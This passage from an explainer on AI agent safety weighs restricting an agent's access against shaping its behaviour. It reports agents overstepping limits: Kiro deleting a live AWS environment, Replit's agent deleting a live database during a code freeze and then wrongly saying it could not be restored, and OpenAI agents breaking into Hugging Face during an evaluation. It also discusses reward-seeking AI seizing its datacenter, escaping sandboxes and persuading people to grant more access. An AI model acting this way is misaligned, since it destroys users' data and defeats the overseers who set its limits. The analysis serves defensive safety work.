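Training the agent with a horizon of a single action might have helped more. MONA gives an action no credit for later success, so an agent trained with it would not learn to search for tokens merely because they help to finish tasks. The search would earn credit only if the overseer approved of it, and an overseer who knew what the file was for would probably object. However, Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA on anything like this. MONA might also help less if the agent came across a token in a file it had to read anyway, because using the token would then take only one more step.

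For some myopic agents, gaining access could itself be the quickest way to get what they want. According to another point in the discussion of Shlegeris's argument, an AI that seeks reward would have a strong motive to control its datacenter, because it could then set its own reward to the maximum. Even a myopic AI would have this motive if it could take control before the episode ended. The length of an episode therefore matters a great deal, since an agent that spends three weeks on a single project has much more time to find a way out of its sandbox than one that answers a single question.

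Access can also outlast the episode in which an agent gains it. A myopic agent might copy an access token into a shared folder just to save itself a step, and the token would still be there when the next agent started work.

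## Should safety work limit an AI's access or shape its behaviour?

The people who run an AI agent can try to improve its behaviour or limit its access. After an outage at Amazon in December 2025, the company and its critics disagreed about whether the AI's behaviour or its access was at fault.

### The dispute over Kiro

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI agent for programming, in July 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, AWS had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro change a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that this took down Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in mainland China.

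In a February 2026 rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as adding that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

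Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* explains how the agent got those permissions. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but Amazon's systems reportedly treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, so it could make the change without approval. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that an AI agent made this one.

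Amazon's argument is mainly about severity. Anyone using that role could have deleted the environment, so the role set the most damage possible, *A*. The critics' argument is about probability, *p*, because an agent may be more likely than an engineer to choose deletion. Both arguments can be right. Any tool could have caused the outage, but some might do so more often than others, and a single outage doesn't show that agents do it more often than people. Comparing them would require counts of how many changes Kiro and the engineers each made with such permissions, and how many went wrong. Neither Amazon nor its critics give those figures.

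Suppose engineers with this role wrongly delete a live environment in one of every 100,000 changes, an agent does so in one of every 10,000, and each deletion costs $1 million. Handing the work to the agent raises the expected loss from $10 to $100 per change, so the choice of actor matters a great deal. But restricting the role so that it can delete only test environments would remove nearly all of the loss in both cases.

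Several parties can share the blame for one error. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks a shopping assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Any one of these steps would have prevented the loss, so pointing to one of them, as Amazon did, doesn't rule out the others.

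During one of the outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, according to Amazon. The company said its systems had let the engineer's error have "broader impact than it should have". Restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented this outage, because the tool only gave advice and the engineer acted on it. Amazon would have had to limit what the engineer could do, or improve the advice.

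### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for its users. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many of companies, according to SaaStr. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and after Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Fortune reports that the agent also wrongly told Lemkin he could not restore the data.

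The freeze was only an instruction. It may have made the agent less likely to change the database, but it did nothing to block a command the agent sent. SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised.

Written instructions can still help, and they made a large difference in Anthropic's sandbox tests. But even the largest reduction in errors, 96%, would leave one in 25, and each of those could do as much damage as before.

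Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had started separating test databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", The Stack reported. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the live database but cannot change the live database itself. An agent that ignored every warning could therefore delete only test data, except perhaps in some older apps that still use one database for both.

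The agent can still change the live database indirectly, through the user. When the user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the test database to the live one, including deleted tables and columns. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who approves them without reading could still lose live data. The restriction also doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing customers' records, which it can still read.

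### Apollo's case for starting with access

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a framework for limiting an AI's access through its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context combines the AI's environment with its use there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps it select targets are both in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. An AI might also have the technical means to open a social media site, which is an affordance, but no permission to post there.

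For each affordance, they advise policymakers and other decision-makers to consider every action it could enable, then grant only the permissions the task needs. At PocketOS, that would have meant considering what the agent could do with any password in the files it could read. They would rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Stix and colleagues would ideally base safeguards on an AI's capabilities and propensities (what it tends to do in real use), but they think too little is known about which ones matter. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether an AI that survives and spreads on its own would need to copy itself to escape human control. Companies also set different thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, while Google DeepMind's was whether a model had substantially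 accelerated AI development. Some abilities might also be dangerous only in combination. A company can remove a permission without resolving any of these questions. This is a good reason to start with access, but it doesn't show that capabilities and propensities matter less.

Their other argument would hold even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. An aligned AI could still have a "pure malfunction", an error or software failure not caused by a misaligned goal. For example, when users of OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 asked what one very rare string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute".

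Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can prove beforehand that an AI will never malfunction in service. They conclude that once a very capable AI has enough access to cause a loss of control, people should assume that it eventually will. The premise is more convincing than the conclusion, because *p* can be above zero and still too low to matter, and most malfunctions would be as harmless as the one with the rare string. A lasting loss of control would probably also take many wrong steps, so the argument is stronger for accidents like CrowdStrike's, where one fault was enough.

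### What each limit would have changed, and what it costs

| Limit | Accident it would have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Kiro could not have deleted the live environment | The agent has to stop whenever a task needs more access |
| Second approval | Another officer in Hawaii could have refused to send the alert | Reviewers' time, and delay in an emergency |
| Cap on rate or total | Knight's router would have stopped within about a minute | Large legitimate jobs stop too |
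| Staged release | CrowdStrike could have withdrawn its file after the first crashes | Most customers wait for new protection |
| Delayed deletion | PocketOS could have recovered its data sooner | Data that people want gone stays in storage |

Only narrower permissions and a cap on the total clearly lower *A*. A second approval mainly lowers *p*. Staged release and delayed deletion lower *f* by giving people time to stop or undo an error.

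Narrower permissions make an agent only slightly less useful if it rarely needs the access it loses. AWS could have let Kiro edit live environments but not delete them. If deletion had been the right repair, an engineer would have had to do it. An agent whose main job was to remove unused environments would be much less useful under the same rule.

A second approval takes up people's time on every change, including the good ones. If a team makes 300 AI-assisted changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 50 hours, the full working day of about six people. Quinn objects that mandatory peer review, Amazon's remedy for the Kiro outage, depends on the kind of staff Amazon has been laying off by the thousands. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of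 the time it had saved them.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for approval before it acts, but Nolan reports that some users let it make more decisions alone, partly to save time. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let it plan and carry out changes to a website, and it deleted the live site and a database holding years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had given the software wrong information about which parts were live. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS.

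Requiring approval only at high-damage access points reduces the time spent on review. If only 5% of the 300 changes affected critical systems, reviewing those would take two and a half hours a day. After the retail outages, an Amazon executive wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of its shopping site (CNBC, cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements.

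Waiting for approval in an emergency could lead to deaths, but removing the approval step would have saved about a minute during the flood in Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025. At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked for an alert telling residents to find higher ground or stay home. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it, according to radio recordings that CBS News reviewed. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that a sergeant approved the request one minute later, but that the alert didn't go out for another 40 minutes.

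The evidence from the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles is also mixed. OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) describes a review that found the process for telling the public about evacuations was slow and convoluted, and involved several leadership roles. Only four staff members had training on the new alert software. According to LAist, a later report commissioned by the county's fire department found "no failure" to issue timely evacuation orders in western Altadena, where all but one of the Eaton Fire's 19 deaths occurred. During the fires, the county mistakenly sent an evacuation warning to nearly 10 million people. An extra check might have caught that error, but could have delayed the correct warnings.

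To limit how much data an agent can delete, a cap has to count records rather than commands. If Replit had limited its agent to deleting ten records a minute, the agent would have needed about four hours to delete Lemkin's roughly 2,400 records, and Lemkin might have noticed. A cap of ten commands a minute would not have helped, because one command can delete a whole database. The cap on records would also slow legitimate work, and a job removing a million old records would take more than two months.

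The cost of staged release depends on how much damage attacks do while updates are delayed. CrowdStrike sends about 4,000 content updates a year. If sending them to everyone at once led to one $5.4 billion outage per decade, that would average $135,000 per update. If staging prevented that whole loss, it would be worthwhile as long as the delays allowed less than $135,000 of extra attack damage per update on average. Most delays would probably do no harm, but a few could be very expensive. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds, so an update that could stop such an attack might be worth little an hour later. CrowdStrike could keep a fast channel for emergencies, but a faulty file sent through it could again reach everyone at once.

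Delayed deletion gives people time to reverse a mistake, but it doesn't keep the service running. When a user removes a live database, Replit disables it immediately and deletes it permanently after seven days. Until then the user can ask Replit to recover it, though the app may not work in the meantime. The delay can also conflict with privacy, because a customer who asks a company to erase personal data may not want the company to keep a copy for another week. Nor does it help with errors other than deletions, such as Knight's trades, which the firm could not have undone by keeping a copy of its old positions.

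### The case for shaping behaviour

Some jobs require access that lets an error do a lot of damage. If Hawaii's alert terminal could reach only a tenth of the state, a false alarm would frighten far fewer people, but a real warning would miss everyone else. When a task needs broad access, safety depends more on making errors rare and correcting them quickly. Stix and colleagues accept that their restrictions make AI less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken those restrictions as AI becomes more capable. Engadget reports that managers at Amazon wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week.

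It is also hard to write permissions that allow every useful action and no harmful one. Deleting and recreating an environment can be a sensible repair on a test system, and sometimes on a live one. An AI with permission to send email can send a helpful reply or reveal a trade secret, and the mail server would accept both. A filter could read each message first, but it would need good judgement, so somebody would have to shape the filter's behaviour instead. Similarly, no setting on the Hawaii terminal could have allowed only true alerts, because the software could not detect whether a missile was coming.

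Stix and colleagues think that more capable future systems could also get around the limits, by persuading people to grant them more access or by bypassing restrictions in ways nobody has foreseen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Training an AI to stop and report when it lacks access would make such restrictions more reliable, because the AI would not try to get past them. That training would reduce *q*, the chance that an error takes effect from an access point the AI was never meant to use.

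But good behaviour is harder to check than a permission. Replit can send one of its agent's commands and see whether the live database changes. Proving that the agent would almost never choose to send such a command could take an impractical number of trials, as it would for System A. Restricting access is therefore especially valuable where a single error would be disastrous and the task doesn't need the access that allows the error.

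The two approaches can reinforce each other. If training made errors a tenth as frequent and narrower permissions made each one a tenth as damaging, the expected damage would fall a hundredfold. But people may undo some of that gain by trusting a better-behaved AI with more. If, after that training, they gave the AI access to systems where each error did ten times as much damage, the expected damage would be the same as before the training, and the worst case would be ten times as bad.
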